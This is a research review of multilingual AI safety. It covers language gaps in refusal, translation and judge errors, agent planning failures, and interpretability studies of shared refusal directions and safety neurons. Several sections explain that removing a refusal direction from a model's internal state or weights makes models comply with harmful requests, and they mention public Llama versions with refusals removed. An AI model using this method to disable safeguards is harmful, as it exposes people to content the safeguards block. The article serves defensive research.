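The new results come from the same test sets, so the prompts alone can't explain the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues ran part of XSafety on 53 configurations, 22 were again least safe in English, with eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from Grok. The older pattern still appears on MultiJail, where OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The direction of the gap therefore seems to depend on the model and the test, rather than having reversed overall.

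Low-resource languages also had more request-specific problems. In Javanese, 44% of non-anchor requests had a τ large enough to count as harder than in English after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single run in those languages is less reliable.

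In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the ten models could use a tool to fetch web pages. They did so for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages, and every model's average across those languages was higher than its English rate. The researchers also sent harmless requests to check whether the models were using the tool more in general. Four closed models, whose weights are not public, fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. These models were worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in Igbo, which calls for a different fix from general overuse of the tool.

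### Refusal or incomprehension

Grok could have looked safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had another model check for replies that showed a failure to understand the language, and it flagged about 4% of Grok's Javanese replies and less than 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones. Excluding those replies raised the unsafe-response rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies, and found requests that got detailed help in English and a short refusal in a low-resource language. But the audit could detect only visible confusion, so a standard refusal from a model that had half understood a request would have counted as genuine.

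Failure to understand the request matters much more in small models. In the tool study, researchers asked models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights succeeded on 99.2% of the English requests, but on only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When the researchers required answers in Igbo or Swahili and examined a sample of the harmless answers, only 17.9% were real refusals. In 79.2%, the model gave the language as its reason for not answering or produced nothing usable.

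Improving such a model's comprehension of a language could make it less safe. On requests that the small models understood, the share of harmful answers after fetching a page was about the same in the lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). The share was lower than in English only on requests they had not understood, at 53.7% compared with 63.8%. These figures exclude requests to copy protected text. If better training data taught the models to understand the requests they had missed, harmful answers might well rise towards the English level, so a team should retest safety after improving comprehension.

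A model may also understand a request and fail only when it has to write. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model fixed answers and measuring which one it assigns a higher probability. This separates the model's preference from its ability to write in the language, but it doesn't show what the model would write to a user.

### Faulty translations and foreign references

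The Stanford group had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all the translations in their language, 945 in total. The speakers judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. These 106 translations make up 11% of a dataset whose creators had described it as natively translated. The English originals have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to prevent credit card fraud. A model that refuses such a request is scored as safe when it may only be over-refusing.

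Poor translation nevertheless explained very little of the overall pattern. Most translations were good enough, and automatic measures of translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ.

Mistranslation mattered far more among the most extreme results. Six of the 50 largest τ values involved severe mistranslations, where the researchers would have expected two poor translations by chance. In one, the Bengali said "medicine" where the English meant illegal drugs. Models were more willing to answer this milder request, and the test counted that as a safety failure in Bengali.

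One bad item can also distort conclusions about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that theft had the highest average τ among the 100 largest values, and suggest that physical harms carry over between languages less well than abstract ones. But a single English prompt about theft, built around a slang term, accounts for seven of the 15 largest values, and native speakers rated its Bengali and Chinese translations as faulty. Removing those seven values lowers theft's published average from 4.0 to about 2.1, roughly the same as discrimination's, so the evidence that theft itself is the problem is weak.

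The researchers looked for cultural causes in 30 requests that speakers had rated as perfectly translated but that still had extreme τ values. The native speakers found at least one cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them. Some of these requests mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. Five of the 12 also sounded less threatening or less specific in the other language, or differed in formality.

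These gaps are a plausible cause, but the study doesn't report how often speakers would find them in requests with ordinary τ values. If speakers also found them in 12 of 30 such requests, cultural distance would not explain the failure. Replacing foreign references with local ones may not remove the failure either. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which examines models' internal activity, finds that literal and culturally adapted prompts are both only weakly connected to what the model learned from safety training in English.

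### Failing classifiers and judges

If a product has a safety classifier, a tester should record the classifier's labels separately from the model's answers, and run the classifier on the same requests in English and the other language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats missed harm and false alarms as separate error rates in each language, because a classifier can have a high rate of one and a low rate of the other.

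A comparison with English also shows whether the classifier's problem is specific to a language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran the classifier ShieldGemma-27B on prompts asking for misinformation. It flagged 6% in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. Igbo speakers get the least protection, but the classifier also missed nearly all the English prompts. Training it on Igbo data could at best raise it to that very poor English standard, so it would be better to first replace the classifier or train it to detect misinformation.

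The Stanford study's model judge, GPT-5.2, was also less reliable in some languages. Two people each graded 300 of the answers it had graded, 30 in each language. Their agreement with it averaged 0.96 in English and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Different model judges also disagreed with each other more often about requests with extreme τ values (17.7% for the top 100 and 9.8% for the rest). Judge errors don't explain most of τ, but they are common enough at the extremes that a person should read those answers before anyone trains a model on them.

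### Using τ to choose what to repair

Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the requests with high τ, but nobody has yet tested whether this works. It's unclear whether it would fix only those requests, improve the model's performance across the whole language, or carry over to other languages.

The list of the top 100 requests also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages as the reference, two lists made with different references shared only about 55 requests on average. The finding about English was much more stable, with 19 to 22 configurations least safe in English whichever reference they used.

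In the test most useful for understanding transfer, the researchers hid all the data for one language and predicted which answers in it would be safe. Their predictions scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that used only each model's average safety scored 0.701. Leaving out τ didn't change the score, because τ for a language can't be estimated without data in that language. Results in nine languages can therefore help a team predict how safe a model will be in a tenth and which requests are hard everywhere, but not which requests will be unexpectedly hard in the new language.

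The models in the study were all closed, and most were small or fast versions, so the results may not hold for open models or for the largest ones. The study also doesn't establish why some model families do worst in English. The researchers did not look inside the models, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

### Failures in an agent's plan

The same approach works for ordinary tasks if the tester can see where in the process the failure begins. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model writes a plan and others carry it out. They compared the plans from 80 cases in which a system had succeeded in English but failed in a low-resource language. The failed plans had lost or changed one of five things: the people or objects in the request,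 the source to consult, the date, the order of steps or the form of the answer.

One question, asked in Kyrgyz, was who had been prime minister in April 1977 of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The right plan was to find the place, identify the modern country, India, and look up its prime minister at that time. The planner instead searched the Book of Esther for a prime minister.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 assign a main cause to every failure by GPT-5-mini, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-235B on 165 tasks in each of seven languages. The table adds up the counts for the three models. "Other" covers planning errors not listed separately and failures that came after a sound plan.

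| Language | Steps | People or objects | Source | Date | Answer format | Other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 48 | 240 | 330 |
| German | 31 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 59 | 244 | 349 |
| Arabic | 74 | 25 | 14 | 0 | 44 | 210 | 367 |
| Hindi | 60 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 52 | 223 | 359 |
| Kyrgyz | 120 | 52 | 8 | 4 | 57 | 157 | 398 |
| Yoruba | 238 | 79 | 3 | 32 | 40 | 57 | 449 |
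| Igbo | 261 | 78 | 9 | 7 | 34 | 48 | 437 |

Plans with the wrong steps made up 10% of failures in English and 60% in Igbo. Each failure got only one label, so any errors that would have followed a bad plan weren't counted. The drop in "other" failures on the same tasks, from 240 in English to 48 in Igbo, therefore doesn't show that the agents carried out plans better in Igbo. Some of the planning errors may have been translation errors, since the Kyrgyz, Yoruba and Igbo questions came from Google's translation program. Human reviewers confirmed the judge's label in 104 of 117 clear cases, all of them failures by Mistral.

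The diagnosis led to a fix that needs no training. Before planning, the model fills in a short form in English with the names, dates, sources, steps and type of answer in the request. The planner and the other agents then receive the form along with the original question. GPT-5-mini's average accuracy over 11 languages rose from 24.9% to 30.5% in one run and by slightly less in a second.

With the form, the three models together gained 25 correct answers in Igbo. The judge had attributed 355 Igbo failures to lost or altered steps, names, sources and dates, so removing the first visible fault usually wasn't enough. The form also helped in English, which makes it a useful general repair for planning, but it doesn't remove the language gap. Mistral gained 9.7 points in English and 4.2 in Igbo, which widened its gap between the two languages from 23 points to 28.

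### Automating the diagnosis

Reading failures by hand becomes impractical with dozens of languages. *MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that answers questions about a large store of test results, such as which languages a given model handles worst. One agent plans the analysis, a second computes statistics, and a third retrieves individual failures. A fourth checks for cultural mistakes and claims that go beyond the evidence, and a fifth writes the report.

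A model judge gave its reports an average score of 8.02, compared with 5.45 for the best competing system. Human experts preferred them in 87.9% of comparisons with two alternatives. These tests measured the quality of the reports, but not whether developers who followed the advice ended up with better models.

Liu and colleagues used the system to examine weak results that developers often put down to a language being low-resource. They sorted combinations of language, task and model into three groups:

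- In about 35%, all the leading models did badly. On a general knowledge test in Yoruba, for example, they all scored between 43% and 45%. The suggested repair is more training text in the language.
- In about 40%, the weakness depended on the task. Scores were 58.4% on the knowledge test, 80.9% in maths and 87.3% in reading. The suggested repair is data for the weak task.
- In about 25%, the fault belonged to one model. Llama-3.1-8B got stuck repeating itself in 14.05% of its answers, and a version of GPT-5 in 0.16%. The suggested repair is to change how the program picks each next token, add training on answer format or choose another model.

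The first group resembles a high γ in the Stanford formula, and the third resembles a negative δ. Both need a further check before anyone collects data. Bad translations would also make every model fail in Yoruba, and more training text would not fix that. The knowledge test may be harder than the reading test, so the scores in the second group are hard to interpret without the English score on each task.

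The system's comparisons can also prevent a bad choice of model. Qwen3-8B scored 11 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on multilingual maths overall but 13 points lower in Swahili. A company serving Swahili speakers might do better to switch to Llama-3.1-8B than to repair Qwen3-8B.

### From symptom to repair

The checks in this table take few resources compared with a new round of training. A failure can have several causes at once, so a team should repeat the test after each repair.

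| Symptom | Check | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked wrong in one language | Read the raw answers for local numerals, separators and scripts | Correct the grading program |
| A task fails on every attempt in one language but succeeds in English | Have a native speaker read the task and any translated tool data | Correct the translation |
| The model fails in English too | Compare it with other models on the same English requests | General training in the missing skill or in safety |
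| English is the least safe language | Look for signs of incomprehension in the other languages | Safety training in English, followed by a retest in every language |
| One model does badly in one language on many requests | Give other models the same requests | Fine-tune that model in that language, or use another model |
| Every model does badly in one language | Check samples of the translations and the judge's labels | Correct the test, then add training text in the language |
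| Most models fail on one request in one language | Check the translation, then look for foreign references or a changed tone | Correct the request, or add examples written by native speakers |
| Few harmful answers, but many confused ones | Ask the model to summarise each request in English | Improve comprehension, then retest safety |
| An agent's plan changes or omits part of the request | Compare the plan with the original request | Have the model list names, dates, sources and steps before planning |
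| The product lets harm through or blocks harmless requests in one language | Measure the classifier's missed harm and false alarms there and in English | Retrain or replace the classifier |

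## How a fix in one language can affect another

A fix made with English examples can affect a model's answers in Yoruba if it changes parts of the model that handle requests in both languages.

### Where languages meet inside a model

A model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its internal state, and every layer updates this list. If an English request and its Spanish translation produce similar states halfway up the stack, the later layers will process them similarly, and a change to those layers will affect both languages.

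In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used a second network to break each model's internal state into features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. In models with 12 layers, features in the early and late layers tended to respond mainly to one language, while those in the middle responded to several. This was true whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text, and even in a model trained without English. It was not true in models with only four layers.

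These results suggest that the early layers assemble tokens into words, the middle layers work with meanings that the languages largely share, and the late layers turn the result into words of one language. An intervention supports the last step. When the researchers switched off the late features for one language and inserted those for another, words in the second language became much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

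A fix in the middle layers can carry over to another language only if the earlier layers have processed that language's text well, which often didn't happen with Arabic. The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of all five languages but still split many Arabic words into small fragments, so the model used its first few layers to recombine them. Fine-tuning on German also changed some features associated with Arabic, a sign that training in one language can affect another, though such changes don't necessarily improve the model's answers in Arabic. The researchers trained models with at most 178 million weights, but they found the same pattern across the layers of a Llama model with a billion.

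### The detoxification experiment of 2024

The best-known demonstration that a fix can transfer between languages concerns toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six base models, which continue a text instead of answering a user. The training data was 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one.

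The researchers then tested the models in 17 languages with about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Some prompts were professionally translated from English, and others were written for a particular culture. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure was the chance that at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, that chance fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

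| Model | Weights trained | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
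| Aya-23 (8B) | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

By this measure, toxicity fell by 92% and 86% in the two small models and by between 59% and 71% in the four larger ones. Llama 3 had the largest fall in percentage points, but only because it started with the highest toxicity.

The training method probably explains part of why toxicity fell less in the larger models. To save computing power, the researchers trained these models with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. When they trained one copy of BLOOM-1.7B with QLoRA and another by updating all its weights, for the same number of steps, the QLoRA version stayed more toxic. They didn't train all the weights of any larger model, so size could explain the rest of the difference.

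Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, rose in all six models. A higher figure usually means less fluent writing. Some of the rise may be harmless, because about 40% of the prompts already contained toxic words and a polite continuation of an insult is less predictable than another insult. But Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23 also became more repetitive. In Aya-23, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.781 to 0.660.

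Li and colleagues checked BLOOM-7.1B for lost ability in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and every score on three standard tests changed by less than a point. One of the tests could hardly have shown a loss, though, because the model scored 27% to 29% on it and guessing would give 25%.

### The neurons behind the result

To explain why English training worked in other languages, the researchers looked at mGPT's neurons. Each neuron has a detector, which responds to a pattern in the model's internal state, and an output, which makes certain tokens more likely when the detector responds. The researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the pattern that marks toxicity in the internal state. From the model's 196,608 neurons, they picked the 100 whose outputs best matched this pattern, then kept the 36 that were active when the model continued English prompts.

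Many of these neurons promoted words on one theme, such as sex or corruption, in several languages at once. When the researchers turned down the activity of all 36 neurons, without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is strong evidence that neurons found with English data help cause toxic text in other languages.

The link to DPO is less direct. The same neurons were less active in all the languages after training, and Li and colleagues conclude that this explains the transfer. It probably explains much of it, but DPO changed every weight in mGPT, so other changes may have contributed.

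### Predicting which languages will benefit

The detoxification lowered mGPT's worst-case toxicity score most in languages related to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

Li and colleagues could partly predict this order with a test called bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 prompts that existed in every language and recorded the model's internal state for each. For each Korean prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the most similar state and checked whether it was a translation of the Korean one. More correct matches indicated that the model represented the two languages more similarly. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the results.

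Retrieval accuracy in mGPT had a 0.73 correlation with the percentage fall in toxicity, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the other three models, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.78. At 0.73, retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell, so it is more useful for ranking languages than for predicting the result in any one of them.

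The experiment also doesn't show that similar representations cause the transfer. The four languages with the smallest falls had the least text in mGPT's training data, and most of them differ greatly from English in script or grammar. Any of these could be the cause instead. Perspective API scores only languages with plenty of text, so the experiment can't show whether the prediction would hold for Twi or Igbo.

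### A shared direction for refusal

Suppressing toxic words may be easier to transfer than refusal, because a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse. Research on how models do this starts from a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Its method is to average a model's internal state over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

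$$
r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}
$$

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. Removing it from the internal state made chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from one language works in others. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and computed a direction from the English versions. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% across languages. Because the experiments intervened on the direction itself, they show that refusal in these languages depends on a common component.

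Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, and Gemma 2 9B then complied with no harmful requests in most of the languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell from 58% to 28%. These figures show that the later layers respond to the same signal in many languages, but they don't describe a usable fix, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

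If the signal is shared, it is unclear why models are still less safe in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In Llama 3.1 8B, a standard measure of separation was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so separation as they measured it can't explain why the model does so badly in Yoruba.

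Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages spoken in Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

| Language | Compliance before | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
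| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Removing the direction raised compliance in Tajik by 7.1 points, out of a possible 8. Because a small possible rise can make the effect look small, Ivanova reports the share of the possible rise, which is 89% here. Adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, a much weaker effect than in Belarusian.

Refusal directions computed from the least safe languages worked poorly. Removing the Bashkir direction raised English compliance only from 4.9% to 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in any language, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. Even if a model seldom refuses in Tajik, it may refuse often enough for researchers to find an imprecise version of the direction.

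The study covers one model and uses machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages studied, checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is least confident in the Bashkir ones.

### Editing the weights with one language's direction

The tests above alter the model's internal state while it runs. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made the change permanent, which is closer to what a developer would release. Their method, rank-one safety injection, needs no fine-tuning. It computes a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that each layer pushes the internal state slightly in that direction.

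They tried the method with English and Arabic directions and tested each edited model in both languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Test language | Before | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
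| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

An edit based only on English improved refusal in Arabic in all three models, and an edit based only on Arabic improved refusal in English. Qwen's results are weak evidence about transfer because it already refused nearly everything. Yi's Arabic refusal rate rose 43 points after the English edit, the largest gain in the table. Abu Shairah and colleagues nonetheless describe transfer in Yi as weaker, and its final Arabic rate was the lowest of the three.

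In Yi, the English direction also worked much better on Arabic requests than the Arabic direction did. That fits Ivanova's results, since Yi initially refused only about a third of harmful requests in Arabic. A team using this kind of edit might do best to compute the direction in a language where the model already refuses reliably, even when the goal is to improve refusals in another.

After the edit, Yi complied with 97.7% of harmless English instructions, down from 99.6%, and Llama with 95.9%, down from 99.2%. The researchers report no such check in Arabic, so the edit may have made Yi refuse more Arabic requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

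### Shared safety neurons and pathways

Two studies from 2026 look for the components that languages share. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron in the attention parts of a model, which move information between tokens, affected the model's output. For each language, they listed the neurons that mattered most on harmful requests and removed those that also mattered on ordinary ones. The remaining neurons were that language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list were shared.

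They then switched neurons off and measured how often the models responded unsafely to AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Switching off the shared neurons raised the average rate of unsafe responses in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. The shared neurons therefore contribute to safety in other languages.

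Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised the rate by 25.9 points in Qwen and 36.8 in Llama, while switching off only the shared neurons raised it by 9.5 and 6.3. Zhang and colleagues call the damage comparable, which these results don't support. The comparison is rough because the averages for the full sets include English, but much of the safety behaviour seems to depend on neurons outside the shared group.

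In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons are too small a unit of analysis. Working with English and nine other languages, they looked for pathways, which are chains in which safety neurons in one layer affect those in the next. They disabled pathways by replacing each pathway's activity with its average on harmless requests.

| Pathways disabled | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
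|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| All safety pathways for the language | 60.3% | 82.7% |
| Only those shared with English | 52.7% | 91.7% |
| Random pathways, as many as the shared ones | 31.2% | 32.3% |

The figures are unsafe-response rates on AdvBench-x outside English. In Qwen, disabling the shared pathways raised the rate more than disabling the full set that contains them. Some of the other pathways may work against refusal, which would explain why disabling them too made the model a little safer. Whatever the reason, the size of such an effect doesn't measure the share of a model's safety that a component provides. Miao and colleagues searched the feed-forward parts of the network, while Zhang and colleagues searched attention. Both found components that mattered, so neither search can have found everything that languages share.

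Both studies also report that languages that share more components with English tend to have lower unsafe-response rates. This is a correlation, and more training text in a language could explain both the shared components and the lower rate.

The two studies used their findings to choose which weights to train. Miao and colleagues trained under 1% of the weights in Gemma 2 9B and cut its average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail in five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%. Ordinary DPO cut it only to 11.5%, so choosing the right weights may matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained the English safety neurons, but on examples translated into several languages. An improvement in Bengali after training on Bengali examples is not evidence that a fix made only in English would carry over to Bengali.

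### Weak links in four African languages

The main evidence against a broadly shared safety mechanism comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers computed a direction for harmful requests in each language and asked how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

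$$
\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%
$$

At 100%, harmful requests in the other language would move the internal state as far along the English direction as English ones do. At zero they would not move it along that direction at all, and a negative value means that they move it the opposite way. These are the results for literal translations, measured at the 16th layer:

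| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. Adapting the requests to local culture made little difference, and Llama's figure for Swahili stayed at about 27%. Not understanding the language can't be the whole reason, because the researchers show Mistral writing a coherent Swahili answer that complies with a harmful request.

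They describe this evidence as correlational. They measured the internal state without changing it, so they can't show that a weak link causes the unsafe answers. They also compared English with only the four African languages, which makes 8.6% hard to interpret. A value for German or French, where refusal transfers well, would have shown how high the retained share needs to be. Amharic words also break into so many tokens that the fragments may distort the measurement.

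The link to behaviour is also weak. The researchers estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of beginning an answer with a standard refusal phrase. The figure was highest for Hausa, at 3.6%, even though Hausa had almost no connection to the English direction, and it was 0.2% for Swahili. Averaging over models may hide a better result for Swahili in Llama, where native speakers found the refusals comparatively good. The measure also misses refusals in unusual wording or in the wrong language.

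### Reconciling the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. Li and colleagues tested no languages with very little text, and Wang and colleagues tested only one, Yoruba, which behaved differently from the rest. The model also matters, since the same Swahili requests line up with the English direction in Llama but point slightly away from it in Mistral.

The studies also test different steps in a refusal. A request must first set off the model's signal for harm, and that signal must then lead to a refusal. When researchers add the English direction by hand, they supply the signal themselves, so they test only the second step. The study of four African languages tests the first step by measuring how far a request moves the model's internal state along that direction. Both findings can be true of the same model. It may be able to refuse in Hausa but seldom do so,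 because Hausa requests rarely set off the signal.

Ivanova's Bashkir results show this within a single model. At the layer used for the test, the Bashkir and English directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the English direction still cut compliance with Bashkir requests by more than half. The two languages' directions were more alike several layers later, so measuring at only one layer, such as the 16th, can also miss a connection at another.

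Two other studies suggest the same. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English internal states to try to restore refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The method worked in some conditions but had little effect, or the opposite effect, in others. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tried to make text more positive or negative in 11 languages and found that similarity between two languages' directions was not enough to predict whether the steering would work.

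The two links may also explain why detoxification carried over from English when earlier attempts to train refusal mostly did not. The toxicity neurons respond while a model is producing toxic text, so suppressing them can work without the model judging the request. Refusal training in English may strengthen the second link but leave the first still weak in Hausa. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

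Before training, a team with access to a model's weights can test separately whether harmful requests in a language such as Hausa move the model's internal state along the English refusal direction, and whether adding that direction makes the model refuse in Hausa. If adding the direction produces refusals but the requests barely move the state along it at any layer, more English refusals would be unlikely to help, and training examples in Hausa would be more likely to. If adding the direction has no effect either, the team should first check how well the model understands and writes Hausa.

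## Which languages to train on

Checks on a model's internal state can suggest whether English data will be enough, but many teams can't access that state. The direct test is to train copies of one model on different sets of languages and compare the results. If English examples repair refusals in every language, a team needs only one dataset. Otherwise it needs examples, and people who can check them, in many of the languages it serves, which costs much more.

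### Four training sets and two model sizes

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most complete comparison so far. They built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages. For DPO, each request comes with a refusal marked as better and a compliant answer marked as worse.

They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. "Lower-resource" is a better name for the second group, because its languages are low-resource only by comparison with the first. Ning and colleagues class Czech as high-resource, and all six languages have far more text than Yoruba or Twi.

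Krasnodębska and colleagues started with public versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B), from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These versions answered most of the harmful test requests, leaving much room for improvement. The researchers trained copies of each on four sets of languages, with 2,889 pairs per language, and tested them on 1,400 other requests in each language. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The table gives average unsafe-response rates.

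| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
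| Original Llama, for comparison | – | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages, and the 70B results support this. In the lower-resource languages, the model trained only on English gave unsafe answers about 12 times as often as the one trained on all 12 languages, and twice as often as the original Llama. Even so, English-only training achieved 88% of the reduction that balanced training did. Much of the remaining harm was in Slovenian and Slovak, where the rates were 19.80% and 13.54%, compared with 2.12% in Polish.

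For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training beat balanced training in the lower-resource languages and left the model much safer there than the original Llama. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models, but their table shows that it gave the 8B model the highest average rate of the four training sets, 3.52% across all 12 languages.

The evidence for this reversal is mixed. It reappeared on RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic text, where the 8B model's rate in the lower-resource languages was 0.42% after English-only training and 2.16% after balanced training. On another toxicity test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, the two did equally well. Each training set was used for only one run, and a second run might have changed the order. The tables also give two different rates for the original 8B model in Polish, 2.25% and 13.21%, so a gap of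 two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Size may not be the reason the two models differ, either. Before the experiment began, the 8B version with refusals removed answered in the user's language 91.4% of the time, down from 99.8% for the original Llama. The 70B version showed no such drop.

### More languages or more data

The balanced set had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, and each model went through its whole training set three times. For the 70B model, the unsafe-response rate in lower-resource languages fell with each increase in the number of pairs, from 9.06% to 5.18%, 2.86% and 0.77%. The number of languages also rose each time, from 1 to 6, 11 and 12, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more languages from that of more data.

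Two further runs would have helped to separate them, but Krasnodębska and colleagues did neither. One would spread 2,889 pairs evenly over the 12 languages, at about 240 each, and the other would use 34,668 pairs in English. If the large English set had brought the rate in Slovenian down to 1% or 2%, a team could skip collecting Slovenian data.

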